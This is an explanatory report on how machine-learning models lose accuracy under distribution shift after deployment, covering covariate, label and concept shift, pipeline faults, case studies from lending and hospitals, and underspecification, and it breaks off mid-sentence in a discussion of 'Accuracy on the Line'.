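# Testing machine-learning models for changing conditions, and the neglect of robustness in AutoML

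## Deployed models, changing data and automated model building

Supervised machine learning fits a model to past cases with known outcomes, then uses it to predict the outcomes of new cases. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, hospitals to flag patients at risk, and factories to predict equipment failures. Before release, a model is normally tested on past cases similar to those it was fitted to. After release, the cases change as prices rise, customers arrive from new places, or a supplier swaps one sensor for another. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when the data differ from those used to build it.

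Robustness is a central concern of validators, who examine models independently of the people who built them. Automated machine learning (AutoML) has made robustness harder to assume, because the software chooses the data preparation, the algorithm and its settings with little human involvement and usually keeps whatever scored best on past data.

### Building and scoring a model

The discussion below uses one invented example throughout. A lender wants to predict which loan applicants would default, that is, fail to repay. The inputs, written X, are an applicant's income, existing debts and type of employment. The outcome, written Y, is whether the loan defaulted. The lender's files on old loans contain both X and Y, and a supervised model is a function that predicts Y from X.

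To train a model, a developer needs a loss, a number that expresses how bad a mistake is. The simplest loss counts 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and its average is the error rate. In practice, mistakes rarely all cost the same. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm, where missing a fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and a false alarm costs a 2,000-kroner call-out. A lender also loses more on some mistakes than on others, but the error rate is enough here and keeps the arithmetic easy.

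Training adjusts the model until its average loss on the training data is low. That average flatters the model, sometimes absurdly. A rule that copies the outcome of the most similar past case makes no mistakes at all on its own training data, since the most similar case to each loan is that loan itself. Developers therefore hold some data back. They score the candidate models on selection data and keep the best one. (Most textbooks call these validation data, a name that has nothing to do with validators.)

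Choosing the model with the best score also makes that score too optimistic. Seldin compares it to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. With enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. A fair estimate needs a third portion, the test data, which plays no part in any choice. A developer who compares two finished models on the test data and keeps the better one has used it as selection data, whatever the file is called.

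When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They split the data into k equal folds, train on all but one, score the model on the fold left out, and repeat until they have left out each fold once. They then use the average of the k scores to choose a model or setting. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) gives 3, 5 and 10 as the common values of k. Each model trains on only (k−1)/k of the data, so a small k biases the estimate, usually towards pessimism. Because developers use these scores for selection, they have to set the test data aside before cross-validation starts, as *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) stresses.

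### The assumption of one distribution

The usual reason for expecting a model's score on old loans to predict its performance on new ones is statistical. Suppose the lender's model errs on 9% of 10,000 test loans that played no part in choosing it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Seldin derives, the chance that the measured error understates the true error by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of test loans. For a gap of two percentage points, this limit is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. If the lender had picked the model as the best of 1,000 candidates on those same loans, the limit would be a thousand times higher, at about one in three.

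The guarantee holds only if the test loans are drawn independently from one distribution and future loans come from that same distribution. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) explains that ordinary "batch" machine learning assumes that the process generating the data stays constant through training, testing and deployment. If the process changes, a larger sample does not solve the problem, because even ten million loans from 2013 give a very precise estimate only of the error rate in 2013.

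Cross-validation rests on the same assumption. Random folds mix early and late loans, so each model is trained partly on loans made after the ones used to test it, which is impossible for a deployed model. Using a model can also break the assumption. Seldin gives the example of a network congestion forecast that becomes wrong because operators use it to reroute traffic. Similarly, when a lender uses a model to reject applicants, those rejections affect which loans are available to train the next model.

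### Covariate, label and concept shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at training and in use. That joint distribution, P(X,Y), splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

For the lender, P(X) is the mix of applications it receives, and P(Y|X) is the chance that an applicant with a given file defaults. P(Y) is the overall default rate, and P(X|Y) is the mix of files among defaulters and among people who repay. The main kinds of shift differ in which of these distributions changes.

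Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, the lender might start advertising to freelancers and receive more applications from them, but a freelancer with a given income and debts is as likely to repay as before.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a lender's default rate might double from 10% to 20% because a rival closes and its worst customers move to the lender, while defaulters and repayers, as groups, each look the same as before. Suppose recent missed payments are three times as common among defaulters as among repayers. For an applicant with a recent missed payment, the odds of default at the old rate are 1 to 9, times three, which is a probability of 25%. At the new rate they are 1 to 4, times three, which is 43%, but the old model still predicts 25%.

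So label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too, but it multiplies every applicant's odds of default by the same factor, so their ranking from safest to riskiest doesn't change. Anyone who knows the new default rate can correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes.

Real loans can show a similar pattern. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three kinds of model on loans that the American platform LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016. The default rate was 15.6% for the 2013 loans and 23.3% for the 2016 loans. The models ranked borrowers about as well on the 2016 loans as on held-out 2013 loans. The chance that a model scored a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer was 0.61 to 0.65 for 2013 and 0.62 to 0.66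 for 2016. But the predicted probabilities for the 2016 loans were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting all of a model's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale removed 64% to 93% of that error.

Shoeibi and colleagues reasonably decline to attribute this to label shift or any other cause, because the public file contains only loans whose status was already settled and omits their terms and the date of the snapshot. Some of the rise in defaults may reflect which of the later loans had finished by the snapshot date. Their correction also used the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had when making the 2016 loans.

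Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If interest rates jump, an applicant with the same income and debts as one from last year is more likely to default. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) cites sudden changes in the economy or in loan policy as the common case. The model's rule is then out of date for the people it used to judge well, even though their files may look no different.

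*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests an extreme case using a prior-data fitted network (PFN), a type of tabular foundation model that is pretrained on many tables and predicts on a new one without training from scratch. When the experimenters reassigned the outcome classes and left the inputs alone, accuracy collapsed, while a detector that monitors the inputs stayed at its no-shift baseline. When they skewed the class proportions instead, accuracy barely changed, but the detector responded wherever the skew changed the inputs. Real concept shifts are seldom this complete, but the result shows that a detectable change in the inputs is not the same as a harmful change.

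These types of shift are harder to separate in lending data than in theory. The 2021 credit-scoring paper's example of covariate shift is a growing economy in which wages rise and a rule that rates people by income slowly fails. The distribution of incomes does change, but if prices also rise, the same income no longer implies the same risk of default, which is concept shift. Even the formal definitions can overlap. If applicants' data fully determined whether they defaulted, a change in the share of defaulters alone would meet the definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this ambiguity by requiring that P(X|Y) also change under covariate shift. Some papers, such as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), use the term concept shift only when P(X) stays fixed. The broader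 definition, which allows P(X) to change too, suits lending better.

### Two routes to a higher error rate

The lender's numbers are again invented. At approval, 80% of applicants are salaried, and the model errs on 5% of them. The other 20% are self-employed, and it errs on 25% of those. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%. The lender's situation could then change in two different ways.

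| | Salaried: share | Salaried: error | Self-employed: share | Self-employed: error | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 80% | 5% | 20% | 25% | 9% |
| The mix changes | 50% | 5% | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| The link changes | 80% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 13% |

In the second row, the lender attracts more self-employed applicants until the two groups are equal in number. Nothing changes within either group, and the model and P(Y|X) stay the same, but the overall error rate rises from 9% to 15%. This is covariate shift. In the third row, the mix of applicants is the original one, and the salaried applicants' files look the same as before. Since the model is fixed, their error rate can double only if people with the same files have begun to behave differently, which is concept shift.

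The second lender could have predicted its 15% error rate by combining the two group error rates in its old test results with the new group shares. The third lender could not have calculated its 13% from the old data, and can learn it only by seeing how loans made after the change turn out.

Because the remedies also differ, several authors have tried to split a fall in performance into parts. Wang (2026), a model validator at a bank, proposes a fixed order of checks for credit models in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*. Performance is measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the widest gap between the cumulative score distributions of good and bad borrowers. The procedure first checks whether sampling noise could explain the fall. It then reweights the old loans to match the new mix of products, and then the new distribution of inputs. Any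 fall that remains points to deterioration in the model itself. At each step, the investigation stops if the remaining fall no longer breaches the lender's threshold.

Wang has tested the scheme only on simulated data. A fall in accuracy still matters when a change in the mix explains it, because the second lender is still wrong about 15 applicants in every 100. Wang therefore suggests separate cutoffs or closer monitoring for the affected segments. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a related split to models that predict employment from census data, to help choose between reweighting the existing data, adding an input that the model lacks, and paying for new labelled data.

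### Sudden and gradual drift

Drift is a distribution shift that unfolds over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it by the start and end points between which the joint distribution changes, and calls the distance between them the width. A sudden drift has a width of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic and new market regulations as examples.

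In gradual drift, the old and new situations coexist for a while, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. For example, a lender's customers may move branch by branch to a new kind of loan. Some authors distinguish this from incremental drift, a continuous change with no distinct before and after. Drift can also recur. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud that spikes every year around Black Friday.

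The terminology can be misleading. Much of this literature uses "concept drift" for any change in P(X,Y) over time, "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X). Covariate shift and concept shift can each happen overnight or take years.

### Natural change and deliberate attack

Robustness has a second meaning that dominates parts of the field. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) define it as a model's capacity to keep reliable predictive performance under specified changes in its inputs. They distinguish adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs altered on purpose to mislead the model, from non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes without malice, such as sensor noise, image compression, weather or the passage of time.

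Attacks and noise need different tests, because only an attacker looks for the worst possible change. A model that copes with thousands of mistyped incomes can still fail when one loan applicant finds out which job titles raise its score and falsely enters one. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since fraudsters who adapt over months also produce changes that look to the lender like gradual drift.

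*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that different communities' understandings of robustness "overlap only a little". The available software reflects this. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source robustness tools, most of them aimed at deep learning and at evasion attacks, in which an attacker disguises an input to slip past the model. Only five had any development activity in the 180 days before January 21, 2026. Fewer of these tools than the label "robustness" suggests can help someone who wants to know how a loan model will perform next year. From here on, this report deals mainly with natural change, and covers resistance to attack where the evidence on AutoML includes it.

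### Validators and AutoML tools

A validator judges whether a model is good enough for its intended use and where its limits lie. In American banking, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes the job. Three agencies jointly issued it in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get changes made. Validators examine a model's design and assumptions and compare its predictions with real outcomes, generally before it is first used. Monitoring then continues as products, clients and market conditions change. Testing may include "out-of-time" data, which comes from a later period than the training data. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, though a bank may never receive the vendor's code or data.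 The guidance is not binding, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary predictive models like the lender's, but not generative AI.

An AutoML tool automates much of the developer's work. The user supplies a table, names the column to predict, and usually sets a measure of success and a time limit. The software then tries different ways of filling gaps and encoding categories, several families of algorithm, and many settings for each. It often combines the strongest candidates into an ensemble, a group of models that predict together. A search over hundreds of combinations, which might take a person weeks, can finish in an hour, and people with little training in statistics can run it. The tool scores its candidates on held-out rows of the same table, often by cross-validation, and most tools choose the winner almost entirely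 on predictive performance. If the lender had built its model this way, the winning score would have measured performance on a population that was 80% salaried.

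## How models lose accuracy after release

A lender's deployed model receives data about applicants through a pipeline of feeds, joins and transformations. Its inputs can therefore change because the applicants have changed, or because the pipeline has started to record the same applicants differently. The model's predictions can also alter later data once people act on them.

### Changed applicants and changed records

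Data pipelines fail in ordinary ways. A join, which matches rows in one table to rows in another, misses some rows after an ID number changes format. A nightly job crashes and leaves last week's balances in the table. A supplier renumbers its employment codes, so self-employed applicants now have the code that used to mean "retired".

Suppose that half of the lender's applicants have existing debts. The model has learned that 15% of these applicants default, compared with 5% of those without debts. The share of applicants recorded as debt-free then jumps from 50% to 75%. The lender may have opened a branch in a town where few people borrow. Or the credit bureau that supplies the debt figures may have changed its ID format, so that the join fails for half of all applicants and the pipeline fills each gap with a zero.

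| | Recorded as debt-free | Average predicted risk | Actual default rate | Default rate among those recorded as debt-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| New branch | 75% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Failed join | 75% | 7.5% | 10% | 8.3% |

The new branch and the failed join produce the same inputs and predictions. With the new branch, the predictions are right and the model needs no change, though the lender would have to recalibrate or retrain it if the newcomers defaulted more often than the old debt-free applicants. With the failed join, the model underestimates defaults by a quarter, because many people with debts now appear to have none. The lender should repair the join rather than retrain the model. A model fitted to the faulty months would put the risk of debt-free applicants at 8.3%, which would overstate their risk by two thirds once the lender repaired the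 join.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, describe the same ambiguity at a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity can fall because subscribers listen less, which raises the real risk that they leave. It can also fall because a join fails and the pipeline writes zeros for people who are still listening. This fault changes the relationship between the recorded inputs and the outcome even though nobody's behaviour has changed, so it can look like concept shift. A method that estimates accuracy before the outcomes arrive will give the wrong answer if it assumes the wrong cause.

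The size of a change in the data does not reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may hardly affect accuracy, while a short delay in one important input can reduce it considerably.

Changes can also enter after the pipeline. A request for an input may time out, or an experiment may send some customers to a different version of the model. An earlier proposal, *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025), suggests an order for finding the cause. The team first works out which part of the system the change started in, then looks for faults there, and considers outside events only after ruling those faults out. The search sometimes ends without an answer, because an unrecorded product change can resemble a fault. The paper illustrates the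 method with scenarios but does not test it on a running system.

### How much the pipeline contributes

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) separated the two causes in a study at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study followed a model that predicts which inpatients will develop a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. The team had trained the model on admissions from 2013 to 2017, using a research warehouse that receives hospital records a day to a week late. Live predictions need newer data, so the team built a second pipeline with a delay of under eight hours. The model used this pipeline to score patients daily from July 2020 to June 2021. Afterwards the team extracted the same patients' data from the warehouse as well.

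They measured performance with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.778 on warehouse data for 2019–20 and 0.767 live in 2020–21, a fall of 0.011. On re-extracted warehouse data for 2020–21, it was 0.783, so the ranking was no worse in the later year, even though that year was during the pandemic. The live pipeline lowered the AUC by 0.016, more than the whole fall. The fall could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval, −0.033 to 0.056, includes zero.

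Calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, gave the opposite result. The team measured it with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 on warehouse data alone and reached 0.189 live, so nearly all of the loss came with time. The paper's abstract attributes the performance gap to the pipeline, but that holds only for ranking.

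Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between the live and warehouse pipelines for at least one patient on at least one day. In the first half of the live period, replacing the live medication histories with the warehouse's version raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. A test on warehouse data would have missed these problems, because staff complete and correct many records after a live model needs them.

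Both causes can affect one model at once. *From prediction to practice* describes a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUC was 0.65 on validation data and 0.61 in a 13-month live test. Prostate scans had grown from 2–3% of appointments to 5%, which is a change in the patients. Meanwhile, the model's most predictive input, a scan reason of "None Given", was falling from 13–15% of appointments to 5–6%. That entry describes how someone filled in a form, so its decline was probably a change in recording.

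*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared the performance of four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation with their results at approval. Declines in performance were more closely associated with changes in which inputs were available, and when, than with changes in the patients. Calibration often worsened before ranking did. The study covered only four anonymous systems and tested no interventions, so it can't establish causes, but its findings are consistent with what happened in Michigan.

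### Decisions that alter later data

A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If its model overestimates the risk of lending to freelancers, the lender stops lending to them and gets no new data to correct the mistake. The model's accuracy on approved loans may stay high.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. Suppose a company offers a discount to every customer its model predicts will leave, and half of them stay because of it. In the records, those customers look like false alarms. A model retrained on the records would predict that similar customers will stay, and the company would stop offering them discounts.

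One model's decisions can also determine which cases another model receives. Leest and colleagues give the example of a company where one model picks the customers to contact and a second ranks the offers to send them. A new contact policy changes the population the second model handles, even though the company's customers are the same.

In hospitals, a model's alerts can affect which patients are counted as having the condition it predicts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both, and the alert would then count as correct. Sepsis rates after the new model's release matched the earlier rates, which is somewhat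 reassuring about the new model. But all four sites had already been using alerts from an older model, so the comparison can't show what effect alerts have in general.

A silent run avoids the problem for a while. Ötles and colleagues kept their scores from the clinical staff for the whole year, so nobody could act on them. Once a lender acts on its model, it can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject and see how those loans turn out, though this leads to some extra defaults.

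### What "91% of models degrade" means

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how models degrade over time in several fields. They used 32 datasets: next-day temperature and humidity in Basel, delays at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports, and next-day closing prices of 11 stocks. They tested four types of model on each dataset (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), giving 128 pairs of dataset and model.

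For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 releases. Each simulation picked a random release date, trained the model on the previous year's data, and tested it on data from a random number of days after release. The researchers then divided the later mean squared error by the error at release, so a ratio of 1 means no change and 2 means the error has doubled. They reported degradation in 91% of the pairs.

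The paper gives no cut-off for that figure, so a pair whose error rose by a few percent over years may count the same as one whose error rose sharply. Elsewhere the researchers treat a model as accurate while its error stays below twice the starting value, but they show that measure for only two of the datasets.

The 32 datasets also have limited variety, since 26 of them cover airports or stocks. Some of the decline on stocks may reflect rising prices rather than a problem that a lender or hospital would face. If a share price triples and the model's predictions stay off by the same percentage, the squared error grows ninefold. Random forests and standard gradient-boosted trees also can't predict much above the highest prices in their training year.

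Other choices could have lowered the figure. Vela and colleagues left out datasets with missing data or abrupt changes, which excluded many of the pipeline faults and shocks that damage real systems. The figure comes from simulated releases of models that were never updated, on data chosen for smoothness, so it does not estimate how many deployed models fail.

Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data, because models degraded even where the data seemed steady. But they mainly checked that the outcome had no sudden jumps, so its relationship to the inputs could still have changed gradually. Their comparison of models on the same data is more persuasive. On one weather dataset, the neural network began to fail after a year of good predictions, while the linear regression stayed accurate for several years.

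### Sepsis alerts and the pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model did much worse in use than its developer had reported, and the model's age was not the reason. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, had put the model into hundreds of American hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

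Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, so the model had in effect learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The two figures therefore measure different things, and a validator who compared them without checking the definitions might wrongly conclude that the model had drifted.

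According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version.

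The second version still produced many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one copied from another hospital could be badly wrong. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The study covers only the months right after each site switched to the second version, so it doesn't show how its accuracy will change over time.

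The first version also issued more alerts when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, yet daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. After nurses complained of too many alerts, the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020.

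The likely cause was a change in the patient population. Hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The system became hard to use, but the researchers did not measure whether its alerts were accurate, so it is unclear whether its predictions got worse.

### Declines measured against true outcomes

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The study used 27.8 million yearly observations of 7.2 million veterans. It found no significant decline in accuracy between the 2016 and 2018 scores. By the 2020 scores, however, the share of high-risk patients who were hospitalised or died within 90 days had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which added an estimated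 18,288 false alarms.

Most of that fall came from a drop in the rate of hospitalisation or death, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The high-risk group is always the top 10% of scores, however healthy the population is, so the same number of flagged patients contained fewer true cases. The study's counts imply that the score caught 48.4% of true cases at the start and 48.0% at the end. This looks more like label shift than a loss of ability to rank patients. It may also explain why refitting the model without the inputs that had changed most did not help.

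A retailer's own marketing can make a model out of date before it is first used. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a large American online retailer that predicts which new customers won't buy again within a year. In September 2013, it could train only on customers who had first bought by September 2012, because later customers had not yet had a full year to buy again. The company launched its first "buy one, get two free" promotion in October 2012. For customers who arrived from October 2013 on, AUC fell from 0.736 to 0.686 for gradient boosting and from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network.

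Before the promotion, large emailed discounts were associated with a higher risk of customers leaving, and afterwards with a lower risk. This reversal is an example of concept shift, but the study has no comparison group, so other changes during that year may have contributed to it.

Accuracy sometimes falls much further. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, models trained before a change in staffing scored AUCs of 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls. These scores are worse than guessing, so the callers the models rated more likely to hang up tended to be less likely to do so. Adding operational data to the inputs raised the AUC of one of these old models to 0.715, without any training on newer calls.

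Accuracy can decline more slowly, as it does in lending. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Its average AUC was 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years' loans. The benefit of retraining is probably overstated, because a loan from late 2014 can default long after the start of 2015, and a lender retraining then would not have had all the outcomes the experiment used.

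Retraining doesn't always restore a model's lost performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks a fraud detector by its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score fell from an already poor 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods, and the best retrained version reached only 0.22 in the last one.

A model may lose accuracy without any warning in its input data. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a mobile operator's model for predicting which customers would leave. The model met its targets in the first two of three overlapping six-month periods, but the share of flagged customers who actually left had already dropped sharply in the second. Neither the operator's measure of input drift nor its count of missing values explained the drop.

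### Models that held up, and one that recovered

None of these studies gives a general rate of decline for deployed models. Researchers choose which systems to follow, and a failure makes a more interesting paper than stable accuracy. Even so, examples of models that stayed accurate are easy to find.

In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a model trained on patients admitted to Hong Kong intensive care units in 2008 predicted deaths among 2018 patients with an AUC of 0.852. A model trained on 2017 patients reached 0.878, so using the older data lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) tracked forecasts of computers' processor and memory use on 16 time series and found no general gradual decline in accuracy, though error rose in some weeks on some machines.

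A model can still rank patients well while its probabilities get worse, as happened with the infection model in Michigan. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports that a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 averaged an AUC of 0.875 over the next six years, slightly above its training figure, but its average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 is optimistic because it comes from the training data, but a hospital planning its beds would care about the 7.42.

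In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, the AUC of a model predicting severe tooth loss fell only from 0.864 in 2016 to 0.850 in 2024. Over the same period, actual cases fell from 101% to 79% of the number the model predicted.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes performance decay as a gradual decline. Some models don't follow that pattern. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tests detectors that judge whether a person or an AI coding agent wrote a code change. A detector for GitHub Copilot's changes fell from an AUC of 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August without any update. The differences between months evidently mattered more than the detector's age. Checks in only July 2025 and August 2026 would have shown a loss of 0.05 and missed the drop to 0.61.

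## Whether the most accurate model is also the most robust

Models trained on the same data can differ greatly in how well they keep their accuracy over time, as the neural network and the linear regression did on Vela and colleagues' weather data. Before release, a developer choosing between two such models usually has little to compare except their scores on selection data. Researchers disagree about how well those scores predict robustness. The question matters most for AutoML, which relies on them almost entirely.

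### Equal scores, different behaviour

Suppose the lender has two candidate models. The first, from the earlier example, errs on 5% of salaried applicants and 25% of self-employed ones. The second errs on 8% and 13%. While 80% of applicants are salaried, both models have an error rate of 9%, so overall accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either. If the mix changes to half and half, the first model's error rate rises to 15% and the second's to 10.5%.

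D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a neural network's starting weights, determine which of these models the developer gets. Some may cope well with new conditions and others badly, but the developer can't tell which from their held-out scores.

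Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which relying on a misleading clue improves accuracy on the training distribution. One skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so any model with the best possible score on those photographs would have used them, and retraining with a new random seed would not have helped. When the training procedure is underspecified, a second run may well produce a model without the first one's fault.

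An epidemic forecast shows how this can happen. A standard model of an outbreak has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. In the early weeks, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so case counts from those weeks determine only that difference. The values β = 0.5 and D = 5 give the same growth rate, 0.3 a day, as β = 0.8 and D = 2. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but with the first about 23% of the population is infectious at the peak, and with the second about 8%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits that matched the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

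The same problem appeared in real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Many variants occur in closely correlated clusters, and modellers keep only one from each. The researchers built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each using a different choice of variants from the clusters, and trained them on mostly British participants in the UK Biobank. All the scores did about equally well on other British participants, but their performance varied far more on participants the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the scores' performance on the two groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British participants but no better on the non-British participants.

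These scores are linear models fitted to a table, so the problem isn't limited to neural networks. A loan file also contains variables that are near-duplicates, such as stated income and average bank deposits. A model can rely on either one with the same accuracy until one of them changes.

In the image experiments, which have the cleanest design, the team trained the same network 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would do best on the corrupted ones. A larger network,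 pretrained on about 300 million images, showed a similar pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

The same thing happened with a medical model meant for real use. The team produced ten versions of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random starting point. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. Two versions had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Some extra variation was expected because the fifth camera type supplied only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size did not explain all of it (p = 0.007).

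These results show that models with equal scores can still differ greatly. D'Amour and colleagues deliberately compared models whose scores were nearly equal, so their results don't show that scores are useless. Similarly, height would hardly correlate with shoe size among people who are all within a centimetre of the same height. To learn whether accuracy is a useful guide in general, researchers have to compare good models with mediocre and bad ones.

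### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They varied the settings, the amount of training data and the length of training. They then plotted each model's accuracy on a test set from the training distribution against its accuracy on a test set from a different distribution.

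In most cases the points, each showing one model's accuracy on the original data and on the new data, lay close to a straight line. Older theory had only limited the gap between the two accuracies, and gave no reason to expect such a regular pattern. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a second set that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. Across 1,060 models, R², the share of variation that the line accounts for, was 0.995. It was 0.984 across 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. The models generally did worse on the new data, but their ranking changed little. Tuning a model or giving it more data almost always moved it along the line.

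The lines are straight only after a transformation called the probit, written Φ⁻¹. It converts an accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 95% becomes 1.64. Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in one simple setting. Each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of cases around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the width of the clouds by γ, and pushes the centres in a random direction. For a model that separates the classes with a straight boundary,

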